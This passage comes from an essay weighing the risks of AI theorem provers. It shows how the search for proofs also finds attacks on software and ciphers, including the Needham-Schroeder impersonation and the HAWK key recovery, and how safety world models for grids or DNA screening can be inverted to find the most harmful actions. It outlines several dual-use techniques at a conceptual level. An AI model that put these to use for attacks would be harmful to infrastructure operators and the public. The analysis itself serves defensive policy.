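index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index above zero means that the model improved elsewhere too. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other areas, and those trained by reinforcement learning consistently did better than those trained by imitation. In the controlled experiment, the index for other kinds of reasoning was about 80 after reinforcement learning. Most of that comes from planning, where the score rose by more than 500%, compared with 37% for coding. The starting model had not yet learned to follow instructions well, so part of the planning gain may come from learning to give answers in the expected form. The coding gain is probably the better guide to what a thief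 would get.

These experiments used ordinary mathematics with a final answer. Training on formal proofs seems to transfer less. *PhysProver* (2026) trained a prover on formal physics problems and tested it on 244 mathematical theorems. Overall, the prover did about as well as before or slightly better, but it did worse on the harder competition problems. *Lean4Physics* (2025) reports only limited transfer from mathematics to physics, and general models tended to do better in thermodynamics.

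Even moving from proofs about mathematics to proofs about programs is difficult. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reasons. Textbooks and websites are full of mathematical arguments in plain language, but almost nobody writes down how to prove that a program is correct. Each program also defines its own functions, which no library has theorems about, and proofs about programs use different commands from proofs about mathematics.

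A prover that loses its other abilities during training is less dangerous if stolen. Imitation training on Lean proofs alone might leave a model good at proofs and poor at most other things, as seems to have happened with the early Goedel provers. Reinforcement learning on a general model is more likely to preserve its other abilities. A thief might be able to restore some of the lost abilities, but starting from a free general model would probably be easier.

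The Riemann proof has revived the disagreement about how far a model's mathematical ability extends to other fields. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing a vast stock of partly enriched uranium. Williams also considers the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding. Even then, the model could be dangerous, because coding is the more useful skill for breaking into computers.

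### Does a strong prover have to be a dangerous model?

The case for thinking so can be set out in five premises:

1. A safety proof about the real world needs a world model and a safety specification.
2. Writing these takes broad knowledge of physics, engineering, software and people.
3. Proofs about real systems are long and unfamiliar, so finding them takes planning, new lemmas and the ability to learn from errors.
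4. Only a general model is good enough at all this.
5. A general model that is good enough can also find flaws in software or help with other harmful work.

It would follow that any prover strong enough for real-world safety proofs is harmful as it stands.

The first two premises are true, but they don't show that the prover itself needs broad knowledge. ARIA's cancelled plan left people and weaker models to write the specifications. Dividing the work this way has a drawback, because a prover that doesn't understand what a statement was supposed to mean would waste time on a badly written specification or, worse, prove it. Aleph's 28 corrections show how useful that understanding is.

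Premise 3 seems right for most software. Even for the short textbook programs that Li and colleagues used, proofs needed 8 to 17 lemmas on average. The premise is less obviously right for the battery controller, where the hard part is finding a function that meets three known conditions. A program built only for that search might find one without using any information about the world.

I find premise 4 the weakest.

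General models can produce strong proofs, but the record doesn't show that strong proofs require them. AI companies have spent far more on general models than anyone has spent on narrow provers, so a narrow prover with similar resources might do as well. How far Premise 5 holds depends on how closely the search for proofs resembles the search for attacks.

The best objection to the whole argument is that narrow tasks may need only a narrow prover. A grid operator wants proofs about controllers for one grid and a firewall company wants proofs about firewalls, so neither needs a model that can solve major open problems in mathematics.

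Goedel-Code-Prover is good evidence for this. It has 8 billion weights, and Li and colleagues trained it only to split up and prove statements about programs. In March 2026 it proved 62.0% of 427 such statements, 2.6 times as many as the best of the other systems tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The comparison was unequal because the general models had to write each proof in a single pass, while Goedel-Code-Prover could search step by step and use Lean's error messages.

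Goedel-Code-Prover's lead did not last. It proved 68.8% of the 189 statements in Verina, one of the three sets of tasks in that test. Seven months later, the harness with Fable 5 settled all 189, counting refutations as well as proofs. An operator may still prefer the weaker prover if it can handle the job, since losing it would matter much less.

Building a narrow prover may still require a general model. Li and colleagues started from Qwen-3-8B, a small general model that anyone can download, and trained it on more than 400,000 examples generated with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. During reinforcement learning, they also used a frontier model whenever their own failed to prove a lemma. The operator could install the narrow prover without much fear of theft, but the company that runs the larger model would still have to guard that model.

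## How the search for proofs also finds attacks on software and ciphers

A safety proof for a program has the form:

for every input x: the program does not misbehave on x

"Misbehave" here means doing something that the specification forbids, such as crashing. The opposite statement is:

there is an input x on which the program misbehaves

A safety statement about a program or cipher either holds for every input x or is refuted by some x. A prover trying to settle the question may find either the proof a defender hopes for or the x an attacker wants.

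Many verification tools search for a proof and a counterexample at the same time. The tool combines the program and its specification into a logical formula that holds only for inputs that cause misbehaviour. It then runs a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. Any values the solver finds are a counterexample, and if it establishes that none exist, the program meets its specification. The solver may also run out of time, which gives little evidence either way. An AI model writing Lean proofs works less mechanically, but a case it gets stuck on is often a good place to look for a bug.

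A prover can also prove that an input exists that makes a program misbehave. If the proof is constructive, it includes the input, so anyone who has the proof can use it. A non-constructive proof shows that such an input exists without identifying it. For example, the hash function SHA-256 turns each file into one of 2^256 possible results, so among any 2^256 + 1 different files, at least two must share a result. This proves that SHA-256 has collisions, but it doesn't help a forger, who needs to know which two files collide.

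### The binary-search bug

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. The program keeps track of the first and last entries still in play, called low and high, and calculates the middle one:

mid = (low + high) / 2

Java normally stores whole numbers in 32 bits, which allows values up to 2,147,483,647. A larger sum wraps round, which means that the computer in effect subtracts 2^32, or 4,294,967,296. Suppose a program searches part of a very long list, from entry 1,500,000,000 to entry 2,000,000,000:

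```
low + high      =  3,500,000,000
after wrapping  =  3,500,000,000 − 4,294,967,296  =  −794,967,296
mid             =  −794,967,296 / 2               =  −397,483,648
```

No list has an entry with a negative number. A Java program stops with an error at this point, and a C program may behave unpredictably.

Some very good programmers missed the bug in this line. Jon Bentley proved a version of the line correct and tested it for the textbook *Programming Pearls*, and the bug went unnoticed for two decades. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) admits he wrote the same bug into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The line can be proved correct for ordinary whole numbers, which have no maximum. It fails only on lists of more than about a billion entries, which were inconceivable when Bentley wrote the book.

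A prover that works with 32-bit numbers could not complete the proof here. It would need to show that low + high never exceeds 2,147,483,647, given only that neither number does so alone. Any pair with a larger sum is a counterexample.

The usual repair is:

mid = low + (high − low) / 2

Assume that 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ 2,147,483,647. Then high − low is at least 0 and at most high, so the subtraction cannot wrap. Half of the difference, rounded down, lies between 0 and high − low. Adding low gives:

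low ≤ low + (high − low) / 2 ≤ high

The addition cannot wrap either, and the middle entry always lies between low and high. In the example it is 1,500,000,000 + 250,000,000 = 1,750,000,000.

The proof needs the condition 0 ≤ low. If low were −2,000,000,000 and high were 2,000,000,000, the difference would be 4,000,000,000, which wraps. A prover that attempted the proof without the condition could find this pair, and the programmer would learn that the repair depends on the condition. One of Bloch's own repairs, written for C, relied on behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined, and Bloch corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

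### Tools that find attacks and prove that bugs exist

Long before AI models could write proofs, researchers were using one tool both to search for proofs and to find attacks. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol, a fixed exchange of messages that lets two people confirm each other's identity over a network. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only that person can read. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted for Bob. Bob sends back her number and one of his own, encrypted for Alice. Alice then returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

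In 1995 Gavin Lowe showed that a dishonest user, Mallory, could pose as Alice:

1. Alice starts an honest exchange with Mallory, who decrypts her message and re-encrypts it for Bob.
2. Bob replies with a message that only Alice can read. Mallory passes it on to her unread.
3. Alice takes it for Mallory's reply, so she sends Mallory the number inside it.
4. Mallory sends that number to Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice.

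Lowe's paper *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996) used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. Lowe gave it a description of the honest users and the attacker, and it found the attack. Lowe then added Bob's name to Bob's reply, so that Alice would notice it had not come from Mallory, and ran the same search on the new protocol. It found no attack on a small system, which supplied much of a security proof, and Lowe proved by hand that the result extends to systems of any size.

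Most programs have far too many states for a tool to visit them all. Traditional logics for proving programs correct therefore allow a tool to describe more outcomes than can really happen. If none of the outcomes is bad, the program is safe. If one is bad, it may be a false alarm. Peter O'Hearn's *Incorrectness Logic* (2019) turns this round, so that every outcome a tool describes must be one that can really happen:

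- Traditional logic: every run that starts in P, if it finishes, ends in Q.
- Incorrectness logic: every state in Q is the end of some run that starts in P.

P and Q are sets of states. If Q contains a crash, a proof in incorrectness logic establishes that the program can crash.

In the binary search example, low starts at 0 if the program always searches the whole list, so the pair 1,500,000,000 and 2,000,000,000 can never come up. In a list of 2,000,000,001 entries, the first middle entry is number 1,000,000,000. If the value lies further on, low becomes 1,000,000,001, and the next sum of low and high, 3,000,000,001, wraps. The program fails before low can get any higher. The original pair refutes a claim about one line of code, but a proof that the whole program has a bug must start from a list and a value that lead to the overflow.

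Le, Raad and colleagues used the logic to build a tool that found 15 new bugs in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library (*Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, 2022). OpenSSL's maintainers then fixed them.

### What separates a counterexample from an attack

An attacker with a counterexample still has to get the input to the program, past any other software that would reject it. The resulting misbehaviour must also be useful to the attacker. Someone who could make a Java service search a list of two billion entries might crash it, but would not gain control of it. Taking over a machine often requires combining several flaws and knowing how its owners have set it up.

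The number of known flaws is therefore a poor measure of the number of attacks. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), from the technology site Clubic, reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had entered the public record that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, or about 1,400 in every 100,000, so nearly all recorded flaws have led to no known attack. But because the total has doubled, there are also about twice as many exploited flaws.

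Much of this work involves no formal proof. A model can read code, guess which input might break it, run the program and see what happens. The Claude agent that attacked lean-zip worked largely with fuzzers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software the company tried, including major encryption libraries. These flaws were programmers' mistakes, and a crash confirms such a mistake without Lean. Removing a general model's ability to write formal proofs would probably do little to make it safer.

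### Attacks on ciphers and signatures

In cryptography, the link between proofs and attacks is usually a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who can solve one problem can also solve another. A typical security proof for a cipher is a reduction showing that anyone who can break the cipher can solve a hard mathematical problem. An attack can be a reduction in the opposite direction, showing that anyone who can solve some easier problem can break the cipher. Finding either kind of reduction takes much the same skill.

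The attack on HAWK was of this kind. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets people check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The US standards agency NIST was considering it as a defence against future quantum computers. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the transformation that turns one description of a lattice into another description of the same lattice. This is easy in two dimensions but very hard in hundreds.

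Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack such a scheme. They had not established whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that an attacker could reach. Claude Mythos Preview found one. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, prove what follows from it. To recover a secret key of size n, an attacker now only has to find the shortest vectors of lattices with n/2 + 1 dimensions. The time this takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so halving the dimensions roughly halves the exponent:

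2^(cn) becomes about 2^(cn/2)

Here c is a constant that depends on the method. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, Anthropic puts the work needed for an attack at 2^38, down from 2^64, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The company's published code takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores, according to The Hacker News (2026). Larger versions remain impractical to attack. HAWK's designers could have restored its strength by doubling the key size, but that would have removed much of its appeal.

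Finding the attack on HAWK took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. At one point an AI agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but a second agent working alongside it found a way to use the idea.

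Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. A newsletter from the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the public announcement. Nobody was using the scheme yet, so no one lost protection. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, told Leiden University (2026) that HAWK had succeeded in getting people to seriously test a new direction in cryptography. Candidates can also fail this late without AI, as SIKE did when researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop.

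The model also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works on a version with seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack but requires 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody can carry it out. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct, because they couldn't run it to test it, as they could the HAWK attack.

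A strong prover could shorten that month by writing a formal proof that the attack works, which a proof checker could confirm at once. That would help both defenders and thieves, though it would help thieves less than it might seem. A thief who can run the attack doesn't need a proof that it works, and an attack that nobody can run does no immediate harm.

### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis result means for ciphers

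The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis sounds more alarming, because an attacker can write the search for a cipher's key as a 3-SAT problem. Given a message and its encrypted form, the attacker lists conditions that only the right key satisfies. A truly fast method for 3-SAT would therefore threaten nearly every cipher in use.

The new method is not fast in that sense. Lance Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a less important factor, it is:

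2^(c × n × log log n / √(log n))

where n is the number of variables and c is a constant. Trying every possibility takes 2^n steps, so the method gains only when the expression multiplying n is below 1. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. With 65,536 variables the multiplier is exactly 1 and there is no gain. To bring it down to one half takes 2^256 variables, or about 10^77. Szeider's figure of 2^131,071, worked out from the algorithm's actual steps, is far larger still.

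Writing a cipher as a 3-SAT problem also adds variables, because each intermediate step of the calculation needs its own. Finding a 128-bit AES key becomes a problem with thousands of variables, so an attacker would do better to try all 2^128 keys, which is also infeasible. Fortnow explains that the new method doesn't improve on existing methods for other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because their translations into 3-SAT also contain too many variables.

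Researchers may find better versions of the method, but Fortnow doubts that this will matter in practice. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he predicts that none will ever beat the kind of solver people already use. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) had ChatGPT work out what the method would do to certain lattice problems. The result was a slightly better theoretical growth rate, with no advantage at any realistic size.

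### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic published a more serious result, a method by which a quantum computer could solve problems about structured lattices. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, attributes the result to unreleased Claude models. Structured lattices have extra regularities that make ciphers more efficient. ML-KEM, which most web browsers already support, and the signature standard ML-DSA both depend on such lattices.

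In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concludes that, if the result is correct, these problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers in the theoretical sense. The time a quantum computer needs to solve them would grow roughly as n^(log n), or 2^((log n)^2), rather than exponentially in n, where n is the size of each structured piece.

Both standards use n = 256, whose logarithm to base 2 is 8, so this simplified formula gives 2^64. That would be worrying, but the formula leaves out large constants. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), puts the real figure far above 2^1000 quantum operations for even the smallest versions of the standards, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. Several of the group's members had seen the results two weeks earlier. The group expects improvements soon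 but does not know whether they will ever make the attack feasible. It is somewhat reassured that the models found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and none of any kind that works without a quantum computer.

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to replace them is the greater risk. The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged faster action two days after Anthropic's announcement, but mainly addressed organisations that still rely on older ciphers, which a large quantum computer could break much more easily. The NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted by Otto, 2026, in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

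The published papers may not include every attack that AI companies have found. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, traced the NSA's advice to upgrade encryption to private disclosures by AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, adds that these concerned unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic. A few days later, news broke that the US government had asked the leading companies to pause AI research on breaking encryption. According to the Axios report quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026), intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. Anyone who stole the model could continue the research despite the pause.

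### Whether proof skill and hacking skill rise together

Researchers could test whether skill at proving theorems is linked to skill at hacking by giving many models the same theorems and hacking tasks, then comparing models of similar general ability. Otherwise, almost any two skills will seem linked, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Anthropic and three universities have built CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for models to attack, which is part of what such a study would need.

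The existing evidence is more circumstantial. Claude Mythos Preview is good at finding both programmers' mistakes and mathematical weaknesses in ciphers, and Anthropic links the model's success with ciphers to the abilities that have let AI models solve open problems in mathematics. The company adds that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) lists proving new theorems and discovering software flaws among the abilities of general models, and notes that developers did not specifically tune the models for many of the abilities on the list. This evidence is consistent with a shared skill, but also with two separate skills that both improve as models grow.

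The experiment by Huan and colleagues comes closer to isolating the cause because they changed only the training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also made their model better at coding, while imitation training made it worse. Better coding does not necessarily mean better hacking, however. The small Goedel provers are a clearer exception because they do well in Lean but very poorly at almost everything else.

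Developers can train models to prove theorems and to find software bugs without human graders, even if neither skill carries over to the other, because Lean checks proofs automatically and a crash automatically confirms a bug.

An attacker needs only one input that works, whereas a proof has to cover every input. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. A model can therefore be good at finding bugs but very bad at proving that none remain. For software, a model that can prove large programs safe is much less likely to be bad at finding bugs, because it has to examine every place where a program might fail and will tend to find the failures.

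This means that premise 5, that a general model good enough to prove real systems safe can also help with harmful work, is fairly well supported for software. The same reasoning applies to specialised provers that work on ordinary code, but it is much weaker for a prover trained only on battery controllers. The counterexamples that such a prover finds are combinations of charge, demand and broken power lines, which are of little use except for blacking out a region.

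## How a formal model of harm can be used to cause it

A saboteur who wants to black out a region would find those combinations very useful, and most of the information in them comes from the world model. A world model used to certify that a controller is safe has to describe accurately how failures happen. Someone with a copy can use that description to cause them, possibly without a strong prover.

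### Two questions about one function

Let A be the set of actions that the operator allows a system to take. For each action a, let H(a) be the harm that the world model predicts, assuming the worst about anything the model leaves open, such as the demand for power. Where harm is a matter of chance, H(a) can be the probability of an unsafe outcome. The safety specification sets a limit L, and the verifier has to show that:

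max { H(a) : a ∈ A } ≤ L

An attacker with the same model looks for an action a* such that:

H(a*) = max { H(a) : a ∈ F }

F is the set of actions open to the attacker. The verifier and the attacker both use the function H. The verifier needs to know only that the maximum of H over F is low enough, while the attacker needs to know which action produces that maximum.

If the verifier succeeds and the model is right, an attacker limited to actions in A cannot do more harm than L. The danger comes from actions outside A. An operator may forbid the controller to discharge every battery at once, but an intruder can ignore that rule. The model will often cover forbidden actions because designers have to calculate H for both permitted and forbidden actions to decide which to forbid.

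Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to err on the side of caution where possible, by allowing for more than can really happen. This makes it harder for attackers to find the most harmful action, but doesn't create the same difficulty for verifiers. Suppose the model predicts a harm of 90 for a poorly understood action and 60 for one that engineers have studied closely, when the true figures are 5 and 58. An operator who forbids both actions is safe, but an attacker who picks the one with the higher prediction does very little harm.

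To do better, the attacker has to test the candidates, which takes time and may attract attention. With a more accurate model, the attacker wouldn't need to run these tests. The operator also has good reason to want a more accurate model, because with one they wouldn't forbid harmless actions.

### Screening genetic sequences

A DNA synthesis machine builds strands of DNA from a sequence of letters that a customer supplies. Medical researchers depend on such machines, but a few sequences could help someone to make a pathogen. One of the applications that Dalrymple and colleagues propose is a system that screens orders for DNA and similar molecules. Its world model describes how the structure of a molecule relates to disease. In outline, it would work like this:

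1. A customer submits a sequence s.
2. The AI system uses the world model to look for a proof that R(s), the risk that s has a harmful use, is at most b, a cautiously chosen limit.
3. If a proof checker accepts the proof, the machine makes the sequence. Otherwise it refuses.

An attacker with the world model would look for sequences with a high R(s) instead. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^200, or about 10^120, sequences of 200 letters, far too many to try one by one. But a model that can score any sequence gives a search program scores to guide it. The model would be most dangerous, and most useful to the screener, for judging sequences that nobody has made before, because experts already know about the well-studied dangerous ones.

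Nobody has such a model, and building one may not be possible. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that a proof relative to a world model doesn't solve the safety problem because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and the speaker would rather spend the time working out directly what might go wrong. This objection is especially strong in biology, where a proof that a sequence is harmless would have to cover every way it might affect a living body, including indirect ways nobody has discovered.

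Omohundro has replied that he and Tegmark never proposed to let a machine decide which sequences are safe. He agrees that AI cannot do that yet. A biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the machine would enforce it. The theorem is then:

for every sequence s: the machine makes s only if s is on the approved list

Like the theorem about the firewall, this one contains no R, so proving it requires no model of disease, and there is no such model to steal. The operator could publish the list, because it contains only sequences the board considers harmless. Publishing a list of forbidden sequences would be much riskier.

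The machine would need protection, since an attacker could otherwise remove the check. Omohundro suggests that the board digitally sign each approved sequence, and that the machine erase its cryptographic keys if it detects tampering. The rule would also have to cover every supplier, because machines without such controls are already on sale.

The main drawback is that the machine rejects every new sequence, including the harmless ones, and much research consists of making new sequences. Omohundro would let a research oversight committee approve further sequences, much as committees already approve risky laboratory work. New sequences would then have to wait for approval instead of being ruled out. The committee still has to judge what is harmful, and no proof covers its judgement. The theorem guarantees that the machine makes only approved sequences, not that those sequences are harmless.

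### Finding the weakest point of a power grid

An approved list is less useful for a power grid, because it can't prevent storms or equipment failures. The operator needs to know how the grid behaves when parts of it fail, which requires a detailed world model.

Suppose a grid has 1,000 lines, and the operator wants to prove that losing any three would cut off at most 500 megawatts of demand. There are 166,167,000 ways to choose three lines. A saboteur who picks three at random will probably cause little trouble, because engineers design grids to cope with failures. But if the proof fails, the verification software may return a counterexample, a set of three lines whose loss would cut off more than 500 megawatts.

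Even after a successful proof, a thief can use the model to search for the worst attack by lowering the limit and running the software again. If the true maximum lies between 0 and 1,024 megawatts, halving the range ten times finds it to within one megawatt, provided that each run ends in a proof or a counterexample. Unless the maximum is almost zero, at least one of those runs returns three lines that come within a megawatt of the worst case.

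In some cases the thief would not need to run the search. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to store proof certificates alongside the world models they certify, and to retrieve counterexamples when a certificate fails, so that AI agents can learn from both. This is sensible engineering, but for a real grid, a collection of counterexamples is a list of ways to cause a blackout until engineers fix the weaknesses it reveals. The collection may deserve as much protection as the prover's weights.

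A grid model is still less worrying than a model of disease. It describes a single grid, and an attacker has to reach the lines or the computers that control them. The operator can also use the model to find and strengthen the weak points first, which makes a stolen copy out of date. A biological model would apply to people everywhere, and nobody can redesign the human body to remove a weakness.

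### The drug-discovery study of 2022

The best-known case of people reversing a safety model comes from chemistry. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues published an experiment with software that a company used to design medicines. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, they had been invited to speak about the misuse of AI in drug discovery, a possibility that "had never previously struck" them.

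The software proposed molecules and scored each one, with a penalty for predicted toxicity. For the experiment, the researchers turned the penalty into a reward. In less than six hours, the software generated tens of thousands of molecules with high predicted toxicity. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new. The researchers withheld the operational details, and nobody made any of them.

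The toxicity predictor was meant to make medicines safer, so a company that removed it to prevent misuse would risk designing more harmful drugs by accident.

The experiment's practical importance is less clear. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, concludes that it showed how easily people can redirect such software and how many candidates they get, but not that the candidates are toxic. The attacker in the earlier example faces the same difficulty. A search for the highest predicted toxicity tends to pick molecules whose toxicity is overestimated, and only tests can distinguish these from the dangerous ones.

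A month after the paper came out, *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable, partly because there are enough chemical weapons already. This seems right for an attacker who just wants something deadly, since a known weapon doesn't have the uncertainty of a new one. But a new substance might appeal more to someone who wants to avoid detection, because inspectors and detectors rely heavily on lists of known chemicals.

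OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, takes the experiment more seriously, treating the result as evidence that some models reduce the expertise people need to explore dangerous chemicals. It also recommends that the organisation look into using similar tools to recognise new threats before anyone uses them. That would help defenders, but it would also create another collection of counterexamples to protect.

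### From a design to a weapon

A weapon requires more than a design. According to the OPCW's advisers, makers of chemical weapons have historically also needed practical skill, gained through long experience of solving laboratory problems and producing larger quantities. They have also needed materials and specialised equipment, both of which can be hard to get.

A stolen world model mainly supplies knowledge about designs. If it were accurate enough, it could also replace some of the tests, which is probably the most important difference between a model good enough for safety proofs and the toxicity predictor of 2022. It cannot supply materials or practical skill, although the OPCW's advisers expect automated laboratories, some of which customers can operate remotely, to reduce the need for such skill. These laboratories are still most common in advanced research, and the companies that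 run them can check who their customers are and what they order.

Recent results in theoretical physics show a similar gap between solving a defined problem and completing a project. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 98% right at an average cost of under $3 per calculation, while the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 54%. Anyone who stole GPT-6 Astra would therefore gain a good deal of skill in calculation. But Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, found the right question and turned it into something to calculate.

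*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested whole projects a month later. Forty-two physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks. For each task, an agent received only a general instruction, of the kind a senior scientist might give at the start of a project. It then had to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. The study tested 26 configurations of models and software, and each made three attempts at every task, for a total of 168 attempts per configuration. No configuration passed more than 46 of them, or about 27%. The best agents failed mostly because their reasoning was not rigorous enough or because they lacked an expert's intuition, and less because of gaps in their knowledge of physics.

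Neither test involved weapons. Designing a new weapon would probably be more like the second test than the first, with the added problem that the designers could not openly consult experts. Still, a quarter is a high pass rate for a machine on such projects, and an attacker can make many attempts if there is some way to recognise a success.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is good evidence that advice alone did not make up for missing skill, though the trial could have missed a small benefit and used models from mid-2025. It also doesn't show how much a model would help a trained biologist, who already has the skill and may lack only the design.

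Anthropic's assessments of its 2026 models are less reassuring. The company has a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and a higher one for help with new kinds. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published in September, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

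The trial and the lower threshold are consistent, since the models are more than a year apart and a company may apply a threshold as a precaution. The evidence suggests that the strongest models may help people with known weapons, but that their help with new ones remains limited. An accurate world model of disease could make AI more helpful with new weapons, because it would supply some of the tests and expert judgement that AI agents now lack.

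### Coarser models

Where an approved list is impractical, designers can leave out some of the detail. Suppose they sort the possible actions into groups and give each group g a ceiling U(g), which is at least as high as the harm from any action in the group:

U(g) ≥ H(a), for every a in g

If every ceiling is at most L, then H(a) ≤ U(g) ≤ L for every action, and the system meets its specification. The proof can use the ceilings without mentioning any particular action. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a more general version of this idea, called a sound abstraction: a simplified model that allows for everything the detailed model can do.

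For the grid, the designers might divide the 1,000 lines into 20 districts of 50 lines each, and publish one ceiling for every combination of districts in which lines might fail. Suppose the worst loss of three lines cuts off 400 megawatts, but the highest ceiling is 550. The proof succeeds if the limit is 600 but fails if it is 500, even though the grid is safe in both cases. If it fails, the operator has to accept a weaker guarantee, spend money strengthening a grid that doesn't need it, or use a more detailed model.

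A thief can still use the coarse model to narrow the search. If the highest ceiling belongs to a combination of three districts, with one line failing in each, the thief has 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 sets of lines to consider instead of about 166 million, though the worst set may not be among them because the ceilings are cautious. A single ceiling for the whole grid would reveal much less, but it would not show engineers where to make repairs.

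For a complicated system, showing that the coarse model's ceilings are high enough usually takes a detailed model. Publishing only the coarse model reduces what outsiders can learn, but the operator may still have a detailed one to protect.

### Keeping the model secret

If an operator keeps a detailed model secret, the theorem is just as strong and the proof checker still accepts its proof, but outsiders can no longer check the assumptions.

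Keeping the world model secret has a serious drawback because it limits public scrutiny, which Dalrymple and colleagues count among the main benefits of their framework. Regulators or members of the public could challenge any assumption they found unacceptable. Ammann argues that as AI does more of the proving, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine these especially carefully. A secret world model hides many of them. Kobeissi could find errors in libcrux's specifications because the library is public.

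Secrecy also gives other people less reason to trust the guarantee, because those who cannot see the model have to take the operator's word for ε, the chance that the model is wrong at any one step.

Cryptography offers a partial solution. A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could publish a digital fingerprint of the secret model, then prove that the controller meets its specification relative to the model with that fingerprint. The operator could not later swap in a different model without anyone noticing. Ammann thinks such methods need further work before they suit proofs on the scale ARIA has in mind. Even if they worked perfectly, they would establish only that the theorem is true of some hidden model. People would still need to inspect the model to judge whether it resembles the grid.

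For the grid, combining publication with confidential inspection looks promising. The equations for electricity are in textbooks, so the operator loses little by publishing them, but the data about particular lines is sensitive. The operator could publish the specification, a coarse model and the proof that the controller is safe relative to that model. Inspectors with security clearance could examine the detailed model and check a second proof that the published ceilings are high enough. The public would have to trust the inspectors about the data, but could check the rest.

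A model of disease seems harder to divide in this way, because the relationship between structure and harm is both the dangerous part and the part that outsiders would most need to examine. For DNA synthesis, an approved list seems the better choice for now, even though researchers would have to wait for permission to make something new.

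## How a prover can be stolen, copied or rebuilt

A detailed grid model and the prover that writes proofs about it are both files that thieves can copy. But the ability to write proofs can also spread without anyone taking the prover's file. Other people can train a model on the prover's answers, learn how its developers trained it, or build their own prover. The developers may also publish the prover.

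| Route | What the taker gets | How soon | What the owner can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights, by outsiders or staff | The whole model, including anything the owner had trained it to refuse | Hours, once the thief has reached the weights | Nothing |
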